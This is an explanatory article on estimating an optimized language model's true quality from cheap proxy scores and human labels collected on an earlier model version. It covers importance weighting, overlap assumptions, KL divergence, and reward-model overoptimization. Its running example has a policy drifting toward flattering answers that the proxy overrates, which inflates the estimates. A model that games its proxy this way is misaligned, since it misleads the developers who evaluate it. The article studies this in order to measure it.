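# Estimating an optimized policy's true quality where no human labels exist

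## The estimators and the overlap assumption they rest on

Developers of language models often train a model to score well on an automatic measure of quality. The measure may come from a reward model (a network fitted to predict human ratings) or from a second language model acting as a judge, and either can score millions of answers at almost no cost. But the developer usually wants to know how people would rate the answers. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so a project may have only a few hundred or a few thousand, mostly for answers that an earlier version of the model wrote. The statistical problem is to use those older ratings and the automatic scores of new answers to estimate how good the current version is.

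*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) treats this as a case of off-policy evaluation, a term from reinforcement learning. A language model's policy is its probability distribution over answers to each prompt. "Off-policy" means the data came from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

An "output" is a prompt together with the answer to it. Its gold score is the human judgment of it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its proxy score is an automatic score, which is available for every output. The labelling policy is the model version whose outputs humans labelled. The optimized policy is the later version, which training or selection has pushed toward high proxy scores. Both policies face the same mix of prompts, and the quantity to estimate is the optimized policy's average gold score.

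Off-policy evaluation traditionally assumes that nobody can run the new policy. But Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, point out that with language models, generating text is cheap and only the grading is expensive. A developer can therefore sample as many answers as it likes from the optimized policy and compute a proxy score for each, and lacks only their gold scores.

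Averaging the proxy scores and stopping there is tempting, but proxies err in systematic ways. Judges frequently give higher scores to longer and more elaborate answers whatever their quality, and Landesberg and Narayan note that sycophantic answers do well on cheap proxies while giving users little. They also measured how misleading the usual error bars become. In 50 repetitions of their experiment, 95% confidence intervals built on raw judge scores contained the true value zero times. (A stronger language model, GPT-5, stood in for the human raters there, so "true" means true according to that model.)

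### The average proxy score plus a correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, keep the proxy average and use the human labels to estimate how far off it is. Write $f(y)$ for the proxy score of output $y$. The developer has $N$ unlabelled outputs $\tilde y_1, \dots, \tilde y_N$ from the policy of interest and $n$ labelled outputs $y_1, \dots, y_n$ with gold scores $g_1, \dots, g_n$. The estimate is

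$$\hat V_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(g_i - f(y_i)\big).$$

The second average is the correction term. If the proxy score averages 0.05 too high on the labelled outputs, the correction term is about −0.05, which lowers the estimate by the same amount. Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

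If the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same policy as the unlabelled ones, the proxy score's average error is the same in both samples in expectation, so it cancels and the estimate is unbiased however bad the proxy is. A good proxy makes the estimate more precise. The variance is roughly the variance of the proxy's error, $g - f$, divided by $n$, plus the variance of $f$ divided by $N$. When $N$ is large, the precision depends mainly on how much the proxy's errors vary from one output to the next. In one application from Angelopoulos and colleagues, testing whether more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human-labelled images with the help of a computer-vision model and 449 without it.

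Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) show in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that when labels are a small fraction of the data, the corrected estimate has lower variance than the plain average of the labels only if the variance of the proxy score is less than twice its covariance with the gold score. A noisy proxy can therefore make the corrected estimate less precise than the plain average, but the estimate remains unbiased.

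The estimate can be biased when the labels come from another policy, because the correction term then estimates the proxy's average error on the labelling policy's outputs rather than on the optimized policy's. Xiang and colleagues show that the bias equals the difference between these two averages. The plain form of the estimator therefore assumes transport, meaning that a correction learned on one policy's outputs is also right on average for the other's. Landesberg and Narayan fitted a calibration of judge scores to gold scores on a base model's answers and found that it carried over to three of their four other policies, including a near-copy of the base model. It failed for the fourth, a deliberately unhelpful policy whose gold scores averaged 0.31 below the calibrated prediction.

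### Reweighting labels from another policy

The standard remedy is to count each labelled output in proportion to how typical it is of the new policy. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the labelling policy and $\pi(y)$ its probability under the optimized policy. The importance weight is the ratio

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

An output that the optimized policy produces three times as often as the labelling policy did has weight 3. The reweighted estimator puts these weights into the correction term and leaves everything else alone:

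$$\hat V_{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(y_i)\big(g_i - f(y_i)\big).$$

The proof that it is unbiased takes only a few lines, and it is worth going through because the assumptions sit at identifiable steps. Human raters disagree, so let $m(y)$ be the expected gold score of output $y$ when it comes from the optimized policy, and $m_0(y)$ the expected gold score of the same output in the labelled sample. The target is $V = \sum_y \pi(y)\,m(y)$. The unlabelled outputs come from the optimized policy, so the proxy average has expectation $\sum_y \pi(y) f(y)$. Each labelled output comes from the labelling policy, so the correction term has expectation

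$$\sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0} \pi_0(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\,\big(m_0(y)-f(y)\big) \;=\; \sum_{y:\,\pi_0(y)>0} \pi(y)\,\big(m_0(y)-f(y)\big).$$

The labelling probabilities cancel. If $m(y)$ replaces $m_0(y)$ and the sum runs over every output that the optimized policy can produce, the correction term becomes $\sum_y \pi(y)(m(y)-f(y))$. Adding the proxy average cancels $f$ and leaves $\sum_y \pi(y)\,m(y)$, which is $V$.

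Replacing $m_0$ with $m$ in that last step requires that an output have the same expected gold score whichever policy wrote it. Widening the sum requires overlap, also called positivity, which means that the labelling policy could have produced any output the optimized policy can.

The requirement of equal expected scores is fairly mild for text. A rater sees the prompt and the answer, so if $y$ contains both in full, the identity of the model has little other way to affect the score. The requirement can still fail, for example if the developer changes the rating instructions or hires a different pool of raters between the two versions. The same condition is harder to satisfy in medical studies, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records may omit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes how recording more about each patient makes the condition more plausible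 but overlap less plausible, because the choice of treatment becomes more predictable. Conditioning on the exact text takes this to an extreme, making equal expected scores very plausible and leaving overlap as the main difficulty.

The proof also assumes that the weights are known. For text, Landesberg and Narayan compute them by running each finished answer through both models, taking the log-probability that each model assigns to it, and exponentiating the difference. In practice, the computed weights can be unreliable. For a clone of the labelling policy, every weight should equal 1, yet the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision) was only 26% of the number of labels. Xiang and colleagues also note that many commercial models do not provide these probabilities. Better access to the models could in principle fix these measurement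 problems, but it would not help with outputs that the labelling policy never produces.

### Weak and strict overlap

Weak overlap requires that $\pi_0(y) > 0$ wherever $\pi(y) > 0$, meaning the labelling policy can produce every output that the optimized policy can. This is enough for the proof above. But an unbiased estimate can still be useless if it varies too much between samples. Many results therefore assume strict overlap, which caps the importance weight at a finite constant $C$ for every output.

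The cap limits the variance of the correction term. Suppose proxy scores also lie between 0 and 1, so that $g - f$ is never larger than 1 in size. The variance of one term of the correction is then at most the average squared weight under the labelling policy, which equals $\sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y)$ and cannot exceed $C$. The variance of the whole correction is therefore at most $C/n$. With 500 labels and a cap of 10, its standard error is at most $\sqrt{10/500}$, or about 0.14. Without a cap there is no such guarantee. *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses a weaker condition than a cap, that the average squared weight is finite, to rule out severe shifts and exploding weights.

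Statisticians who work on missing data state overlap differently, as a condition on the probability that an item received a label. The two versions translate into each other, in line with the remark in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) that problems with data missing at random can be recast as problems of shifted distributions. Pool the $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled outputs and pick one at random. Given that its text is $y$, the probability that it is one of the labelled ones is

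$$\frac{n\,\pi_0(y)}{n\,\pi_0(y)+N\,\pi(y)} = \frac{1}{1+(N/n)\,w(y)}.$$

An upper bound on the weight is therefore equivalent to a lower bound on the labelling probability. With 500 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled outputs, a maximum weight of 10 means that every output had at least a 1-in-201 chance of being labelled. The missing-data version usually also bounds the labelling probability away from 1. Unbiasedness doesn't require this upper bound here, because an output that only the labelling policy produces has weight zero and drops out of the correction.

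*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that strict overlap restricts the two populations as wholes, not just individual outputs. In several settings, if the cap holds while the number of recorded features grows, the average difference between the populations' feature means must shrink to zero. This matters for text, which has a great many features. The probability of an answer is also a product over its tokens (the word fragments a model generates in sequence), so small differences compound, as Xiang and colleagues stress. If the optimized policy makes each of 500 tokens 5% more probable than the labelling policy did, the weight of the whole answer is $1.05^{500}$, about 39 billion.

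### Structural and practical violations

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) distinguish two kinds of overlap violation in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*. In a structural violation, part of the population has no chance of being in the relevant group. Here, that part is the outputs the labelling policy could never have produced. The data then do not determine the quantity of interest, and collecting more labels from the same source would not change that. In a practical violation, the chance is positive but tiny. An infinite sample would determine the quantity, but a realistic sample contains few or none of the relevant cases, so the estimates have very large variance.

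Language models can produce both structural and practical violations of overlap. A model that samples from its full probability distribution gives every string of tokens some positive probability, so weak overlap holds in theory and any violation is practical. But many systems sample only from the more probable tokens at each step, which gives many strings a probability of exactly zero. The earlier model also gives zero probability to answers that exceed its length limit, that its content filter blocks, or that require a tool only the new version can call. A developer can also create a structural violation after the answers are generated, by sending only the English ones to the raters.

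It is hard to tell from a finite sample which kind of violation is present. If a type of answer made up one in a thousand of the labelling policy's outputs, a sample of 500 labels would contain none of that type about 61% of the time, and the data would look the same as if the policy could never produce it. The distinction still matters because enough new labels from the same policy can repair a practical violation but not a structural one.

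### How recent work states the condition

The literature on prediction-powered estimates states these assumptions openly. In the original paper, Angelopoulos and colleagues extended their method to shifted data, but required that the weights be known and that the new distribution put no probability where the labelled one has none. Song and colleagues list the first core assumption of the unweighted method as labelled and unlabelled items coming from the same population. They add that extensions to non-random labelling explicitly require positivity, although one of the methods they review lets overlap weaken as the sample grows. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, state the strict form of overlap as a numbered assumption that, for some positive $\epsilon$, the labelling probability lies between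 $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ for every item.

Double robustness does not remove the need for overlap. Doubly robust estimators remain consistent if either the weights or the model of the gold score is correct, but no correct weight exists for an output that had zero probability of being labelled. The estimate then depends entirely on the proxy score being right about outputs that no human has rated, and those may be exactly the outputs that the policy learned to produce because they raise the proxy score.

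Xiang and colleagues relax the condition in a different way. They replace each text with an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other, and require only that the labelling policy reach every region of this space that the new policy reaches. That is much easier to satisfy than overlap on exact strings, but they must also assume that the proxy's error depends only on the embedding and changes gradually across the space. They call their overlap condition reasonable because both policies answer the same prompts and share a space of possible answers, and they report empirical support for it on two public datasets. The policies they evaluated were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mixture of Claude's answers with human ones. Nobody had trained these policies against the judges in the experiment. A shared space of possible answers is a much weaker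 reason to expect overlap when training has pushed the new policy toward answers the judge overrates.

### A running example

In a small example, every answer is plain, polished or flattering, and all answers of the same type get the same proxy score.

| Type of answer | Share under the labelling policy | Mean gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Polished | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
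| Flattering | 0 | 0.2 (unknown to the analyst) | 0.95 |

The assumption of equal expected scores is stronger when answers are grouped into types than it was for exact text, because a plain answer from a later policy must be as good, on average, as a plain answer from the labelling policy. The example assumes that this holds and that there are enough labels to ignore sampling error. Raters have scored plain and polished answers, so the analyst knows that the proxy score is 0.05 too high on both, but no rater has seen a flattering answer.

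Take a later policy that gives plain answers half the time and polished answers half the time. Overlap holds, since the labelling policy produced both types. The proxy average is $0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.65$. The importance weights are $0.5/0.7$, about 0.71, for plain answers and $0.5/0.3$, about 1.67, for polished ones, so even strict overlap holds, with a low cap. The correction term is

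$$0.70 \times \frac{0.5}{0.7} \times (-0.05) + 0.30 \times \frac{0.5}{0.3} \times (-0.05) = -0.05,$$

and the estimate is 0.60. The true average gold score is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.60$, so the estimate is correct. A plain average of the human labels would have given 0.56, which is the quality of the old policy.

With these numbers, the weights don't change the correction, because the proxy's error is the same for both types. If the proxy score of polished answers were 0.80, its error on them would be 0.10 and the proxy average would be 0.675. The unweighted correction would then be −0.065, giving an estimate of 0.61, which is slightly too high. The weighted correction would be −0.075, giving 0.60 again.

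If training optimizes the proxy score more strongly, the policy moves toward flattering answers, which have the highest score, 0.95. The optimized policy then gives plain answers 10% of the time, polished answers 30% and flattering answers 60%. The importance weight of a flattering answer is 0.60 divided by zero, which is undefined.

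## How optimization moves a policy away from its labels

Labels lose most of their value long before the labelling policy's probability of an output reaches zero, as it did for flattering answers. Short formulas show how fast this happens for two common ways of optimizing a proxy score.

The formulas use the KL divergence and the effective share. The KL divergence is the average of $\log w$ over the optimized policy's outputs, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The effective share is the effective sample size divided by the number of labels. In a large sample it is about $1/E_0[w^2]$, where $E_0$ is the average over the labelling policy's outputs. If the size of the proxy's error is unrelated to the weight, reweighting multiplies the variance of the correction term by about $E_0[w^2]$.

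### Selecting the best of n answers

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose the answers come from the labelling policy, and let $u$ be an answer's rank, meaning the fraction of the labelling policy's answers to that prompt with a lower proxy score. Without ties, the rank of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The kept answer has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, against a density of 1 for the labelling policy, so the importance weight is

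$$w(u) = n\,u^{n-1}.$$

The largest weight is $n$, at the top rank. Under the optimized policy $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives the KL divergence, and a second integral gives the average squared weight:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}, \qquad E_0[w^2] = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

The effective share is $(2n-1)/n^2$, or roughly $2/n$.

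| n | KL divergence (nats) | Effective share | Worth of 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.1% | 121 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 0.78% | 8 |

Best-of-256 picks an answer in the top 0.27% for its prompt half the time, and 1,000 random labels include fewer than three such answers on average. Strict overlap still holds, with a cap of $n$. But for $n = 256$ and 1,000 labels, the earlier bound on the standard error of the correction is $\sqrt{256/1000}$, about 0.51, or roughly half the width of the score range.

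### Training with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities directly. A common objective is the average proxy score $f(y)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. Under the policy that maximizes this objective, the probability of each answer $y$ is its probability under the reference policy times $\exp(f(y)/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) starts from this closed form, which statisticians call an exponential tilt. If the reference policy is also the labelling policy, the multiplier after rescaling is the importance weight.

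Suppose proxy scores under the labelling policy are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every prompt. Let $z$ be an answer's proxy score measured in standard deviations from the average, and let $t = \sigma/\beta$. The weight is then $w = \exp(tz - t^2/2)$. Multiplying the normal density by this weight shifts it, so that under the optimized policy $z$ has mean $t$ and the same spread as before. It follows that

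$$\mathrm{KL} = t\cdot t - \frac{t^2}{2} = \frac{t^2}{2}, \qquad E_0[w^2] = e^{-t^2}E_0[e^{2tz}] = e^{t^2} = e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The effective share of the labels is $\exp(-2\,\mathrm{KL})$, which is 13.5% at 1 nat, 1.8% at 2 nats and 0.25% at 3 nats. At 3 nats, 1,000 labels have an effective sample size of two or three.

Best-of-64 has a slightly larger KL divergence, 3.17 nats, and gives 1,000 labels an effective sample size of 31. The difference comes from the largest weights, which best-of-$n$ caps at $n$ and the normal tilt leaves uncapped. The KL divergence therefore doesn't determine the effective share, but it does limit it to at most $\exp(-\mathrm{KL})$ for any optimization method, or 5% at 3 nats. The normal formula is an approximation for real systems, because a proxy score between 0 and 1 imposes some cap on the weights and a trained model only approximates the ideal tilted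 policy.

### How many labels would be enough

A calculation based on the average squared weight may be too pessimistic. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that reweighting needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples if the log weights of the optimized policy's outputs cluster around their average. The average error is small with many more samples than this, but with many fewer, the sample average of the weights, which should be 1, is very likely to fall well below 1. This happens because a typical output of the optimized policy has a weight near $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$, so the labelling policy produces such outputs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ times less often, and a much smaller sample probably contains none.

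At 3 nats, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 20, but the average squared weight under the normal tilt is about 400 because it comes mostly from answers that the optimized policy rarely produces. The policy's answers centre on a proxy score 2.4 standard deviations above the old average, while the answers that contribute most to the average squared weight score around 4.9 standard deviations above it. The policy scores that high less than 1% of the time. Missing those answers hardly changes the average of a bounded score, but their squared weights account for most of the variance. For best-of-$n$, whose weights are capped, the two figures are close, at about $n/e$ and $n/2$.

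*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) compares the two criteria for a normal distribution shifted by 2.5 standard deviations, a KL divergence of 3.1 nats. The minimum sample size is about 14 by the KL criterion and about 350 by the second-moment criterion. The second-moment figures come from a simulation with 100 million draws and appear to be too low, probably because even that many draws include almost none of the extreme values that make up most of the second moment. The exact formula gives about 430 for this shift and about 170,000 for a shift of 3.5 standard deviations, where the paper's table has roughly 10,000.

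The figure of 20 is a threshold, and a developer shouldn't plan a labelling budget around it. For the normal tilt at 3 nats with 1,000 labels, Chatterjee and Diaconis's bound on the average error is about 1.3, which guarantees nothing about a score between 0 and 1. They did not try to make their bounds tight, so the real error may be much smaller. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, add that the bound's main term shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples. They also give an example where the KL divergence is finite, so the KL criterion still applies, but the second moment is infinite, and so is the estimator's variance.

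Both late-2026 papers on this question stress the condition that log weights cluster, and Li and colleagues point out that the theorem is informative only when they do. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. In a sequence of increasingly hard problems, the reweighted estimate of a probability converges to the truth if and only if the weight of an output drawn from the target, divided by the number of samples, tends to zero. For best-of-$n$, the number of labels must therefore grow faster than $n$. If the spread of the log weights grows without limit, they show that the sample must exceed $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ by a factor whose logarithm is much larger than that spread. Under the normal tilt the spread is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or 2.4 at 3 nats, so a margin of just one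 spread multiplies the required sample by about 12.

The running example shows how badly the rule can fail without clustering. Suppose flattering answers made up one in a million of the labelling policy's outputs rather than none, and the optimized policy still flatters 60% of the time. A flattering answer then has weight 600,000. The KL divergence is

$$0.6\log(600{,}000) + 0.3\log 1 + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 7.8 \text{ nats},$$

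and $\exp(7.8)$ is about 2,400. Yet 2,400 labels would have only a 0.24% chance of including even one flattering answer. The log weight is 13.3 for flattering answers and zero or less for the others, so its average describes neither group. The condition of Beh and colleagues gives the right order of magnitude, which is many more than 600,000 labels. A policy that has learned one rare new habit has weights of this kind.

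### Positive probability without coverage

For a language model, a share of one in a million is more realistic than a share of exactly zero. At each step the network computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so sampling from the full probabilities guarantees weak overlap.

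That guarantee can be of little use. In the one-in-a-million case with 1,000 labels, flattering answers should contribute $0.60 \times (0.2 - 0.95) = -0.45$ to the correction term. But 999 datasets out of 1,000 contain no flattering answers, so their contribution is zero. In the remaining one, a single flattering answer with weight 600,000 contributes $600{,}000/1{,}000 \times (-0.75) = -450$. The average over all datasets is −0.45, as the proof of unbiasedness requires, but no individual dataset gives a value close to that.

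Structural violations come from parts of the system outside the softmax, such as truncated sampling, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. Suppose the labelled answers were sampled with the bottom 1% of probability discarded at every token, and the new policy is the same model without truncation. A 500-token answer from the new policy avoids every discarded token with probability $0.99^{500}$, about 0.7%. More than 99% of such answers therefore could not have appeared in the labelled sample, although most are probably no different in quality. This is a reason to compare answers by type or embedding, as Xiang and colleagues do, rather than word for word.

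New tools and new kinds of prompt create gaps in label coverage that matter more for quality. If the developer adds medical questions after labelling is finished, no answer to them overlaps with the labelled data, even if the model has barely changed.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) notes that if the KL divergence from the reference policy is finite, the optimized policy produces only outputs that the reference policy can also produce. A finite reading during training does not prove that there is no structural violation, because training software typically computes the divergence from the full softmax probabilities of the starting model. The labelled answers may have come from a different version, with truncated sampling and without the new tools, and the divergence from the policy that produced them could still be infinite.

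Long answers make practical violations worse, because the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If training shifts each token's distribution by only 0.01 nats, a 500-token answer has a divergence of 5 nats, and $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 150. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens doubles the divergence to 10 nats and squares the sample requirement, to about 22,000. Chatterjee and Diaconis work through a similar case with coin flips. By their formulas, reweighting 100 flips of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time takes about 3,700 samples under the KL criterion and 2.8 million under the second-moment one.

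Long answers are a problem only if the policies differ at many tokens. Sanz-Alonso notes that distributions with more dimensions tend to be further apart but need not be. Best-of-16 is 1.84 nats from the labelling policy whether its answers have ten tokens or ten thousand, because it selects among whole answers sampled from that policy.

### Why the proxy is too high where labels are missing

The unweighted correction would still be right if labels were missing at random, but they are not, because optimization moves the policy toward answers with high proxy scores. A score can be high because the answer is good or because the proxy overrates it. Answers that the proxy underrates become less common, so their errors no longer offset the errors on overrated answers.

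Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the simplest version of this argument in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Among answers with a given proxy score, the noise's average share of any excess over the mean equals its share of the proxy's variance. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise makes up a quarter of its variance, the normal tilt at 3 nats raises the average proxy score by about 0.245, of which 0.06 is error. A correction learned on the labelling policy's outputs would miss that 0.06.

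In this simple case the gold score still improves, but by less than the proxy score does. Gao and colleagues, however, observed gold scores that rose and then fell as optimization continued, which independent normal noise cannot cause. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy leaving the range of outputs on which the reward model was trained. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. If the same older model version supplied both the reward model's training data and the evaluation labels, the proxy becomes unreliable in roughly the same region where labels are missing.

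Their experiment avoided the cost of human ratings by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized GPT-3-era language models against each proxy, by best-of-$n$ and by reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

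$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above). The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline.

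Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. By the earlier formula, 1,000 labels from the starting policy give the same precision as two labels from the optimized policy at $n = 1{,}000$. At $n = 60{,}000$, it takes 30,000 labels from the starting policy to match one from the optimized policy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimization, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

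One question in their appendix asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48 (on a scale where the starting policy averages zero). The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. However, the best of 30,000 had a gold score of 0.55. Single questions are noisy, so the decline is clear only in averages over many of them.

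Rafailov and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. When they allowed more divergence from the reference policy, models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the synthetic design with newer models to ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-$N$ up to $N = 8{,}192$ (8 nats) and a simulated exponential tilt. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold score at any $N$. A developer who relies on old human labels can't find this peak,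 because doing so requires gold scores for the optimized outputs.

Peak quality grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. The $R^2$ of this curve (the fraction of variation that the fit explains) was 0.970 to 0.992 with noiseless labels and 0.947 to 0.963 with noisy ones. The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for slow growth. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-$N$, $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies on the proxies or use human preferences, and they list both as future work.

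Under their theory, in an idealized model where gold scores are independent normal draws, a policy should move about $\log(pM)$ nats from the reference, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $p$ is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Each further nat therefore takes about 2.7 times as many training comparisons and, by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, about 2.7 times as many evaluation labels from the old policy. A developer who doubles the training comparisons and optimizes to the recommended distance would then need about twice as many old-policy labels to measure the result.

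## What reweighted estimates report when labels are missing

Each estimator still returns an ordinary-looking number when an importance weight is undefined. The estimators use weights only for labelled outputs, none of which is flattering, so they never divide by zero.

In the running example, the optimized policy's true average gold score is

$$0.10\times0.5+0.30\times0.7+0.60\times0.2=0.05+0.21+0.12=0.38.$$

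The analyst can calculate the first two terms, which add up to 0.26, but not the third. The 0.60 in that term is the uncovered share $\varepsilon$, the fraction of the optimized policy's outputs that lie where there are no usable labels. Every estimate in the table equals 0.26 plus 0.60 times some score for flattering answers, and the estimators differ only in that score.

| Estimator | Estimate | Implied score of flattering answers |
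|---|---|---|
| Weighted gold labels | 0.26 | 0 |
| Weighted gold labels, weights rescaled to average 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Proxy average plus weighted correction | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Proxy average plus correction with rescaled weights | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| True value | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The weights are $0.10/0.70$, about 0.14, for plain answers and $0.30/0.30=1$ for polished ones. Weighting the gold labels alone gives 0.26 because flattering answers add nothing to the sum, as if each had scored zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that, in general, the bias is minus the expected reward on the actions the old policy never took. Here the bias is $-0.60\times0.2=-0.12$.

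Zero has no special meaning on a rating scale, so this assumption depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If the same ratings ran from −1 to 0, the weighted average would be −0.14, or 0.86 on the original scale, because zero would then be the best possible score. Without further assumptions, the true average could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.86. Sachdeva and colleagues found in their experiments that shifting rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 seriously harmed policies trained with this estimator.

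Rescaling removes the dependence on units. The weights average 0.40 over the labelled outputs instead of 1, so rescaling divides 0.26 by 0.40, which gives 0.65. The hidden assumption is now that the policy's flattering answers are as good, on average, as its plain and polished ones.

The combined estimator adds a weighted correction of −0.02 to the proxy average of 0.85. The correction covers only plain and polished answers, so flattering answers keep their full proxy score of 0.95. With rescaled weights the correction is −0.05, which would be right only if the proxy overrated flattering answers by the same 0.05 as the others, but it overrates them by 0.75.

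The estimators that use the proxy have the largest errors here, 0.45 and 0.42. They would have been the most accurate if the proxy had scored flattering answers correctly, but the policy writes so many of those answers because the proxy overrates them. The labelling policy's average gold score was 0.56, so a developer relying on the combined estimate would conclude that training had raised quality to 0.83, when training had lowered it to 0.38.

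### Why double robustness gives no protection

A doubly robust estimator replaces the fixed proxy with a fitted model of the gold score, $\hat m$, and uses estimated weights $\hat w$. Repeating the earlier proof with these estimates, and splitting the outputs into those the labelling policy can produce and those it can't, gives its bias:

$$\sum_{\pi_0(y)>0}\pi_0(y)\,\big(w(y)-\hat w(y)\big)\big(\hat m(y)-m(y)\big)\;+\sum_{\pi_0(y)=0}\pi(y)\,\big(\hat m(y)-m(y)\big).$$

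The first sum multiplies the error in the weights by the error in the model, so it is zero if either error is zero, a property called double robustness. The second sum contains no weights. It equals the uncovered share times the model's average error there, and only a correct model of unlabelled outputs can make it zero.

Suppose the analyst in the running example notices that the proxy is 0.05 too high on labelled answers and subtracts 0.05 from every score. The model is now exactly right on plain and polished answers, and so are the weights. Both would pass any test on labelled data, yet the estimate is 0.80. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that reward models in general have the same problem. An optimized policy may favour outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data, and accurate predictions on the old distribution don't guarantee accurate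 predictions on those outputs.

How much this matters depends on how well the model extrapolates. Sachdeva and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on image classification and credit-card data with some actions unsupported. It was among the best methods as long as its regression model was good, but performance dropped substantially when they weakened the regression by removing input features. They had trained the policies to maximize the doubly robust estimate, so a policy could come to favor unsupported actions that the regression overrated. A language model can similarly come to favor outputs that an evaluation proxy overrates when its developer trains it against that proxy.

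Double robustness also weakens when labels are merely rare. *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (Yang, Thomas and Li, 2026) simulated a medical treatment with a true effect of 1, using 10,000 datasets of 500 patients for each scenario. With correct weights and a wrong outcome model, the doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.14 under good overlap and 2.11 under poor overlap. The wrong outcome model by itself had an error of 1.09. Adding correct weights removed nearly all of the bias, as the theory predicts, but added so much variance that the error roughly doubled. When both models were correct, the doubly robust error under poor overlap was 0.47, against 0.14 for the outcome model alone.

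### Why the interval can be narrow

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the analyst collected the same kind of data again. New labeled data from the old policy would again contain no flattering answers, so the error of 0.45 would recur each time without adding to the variation.

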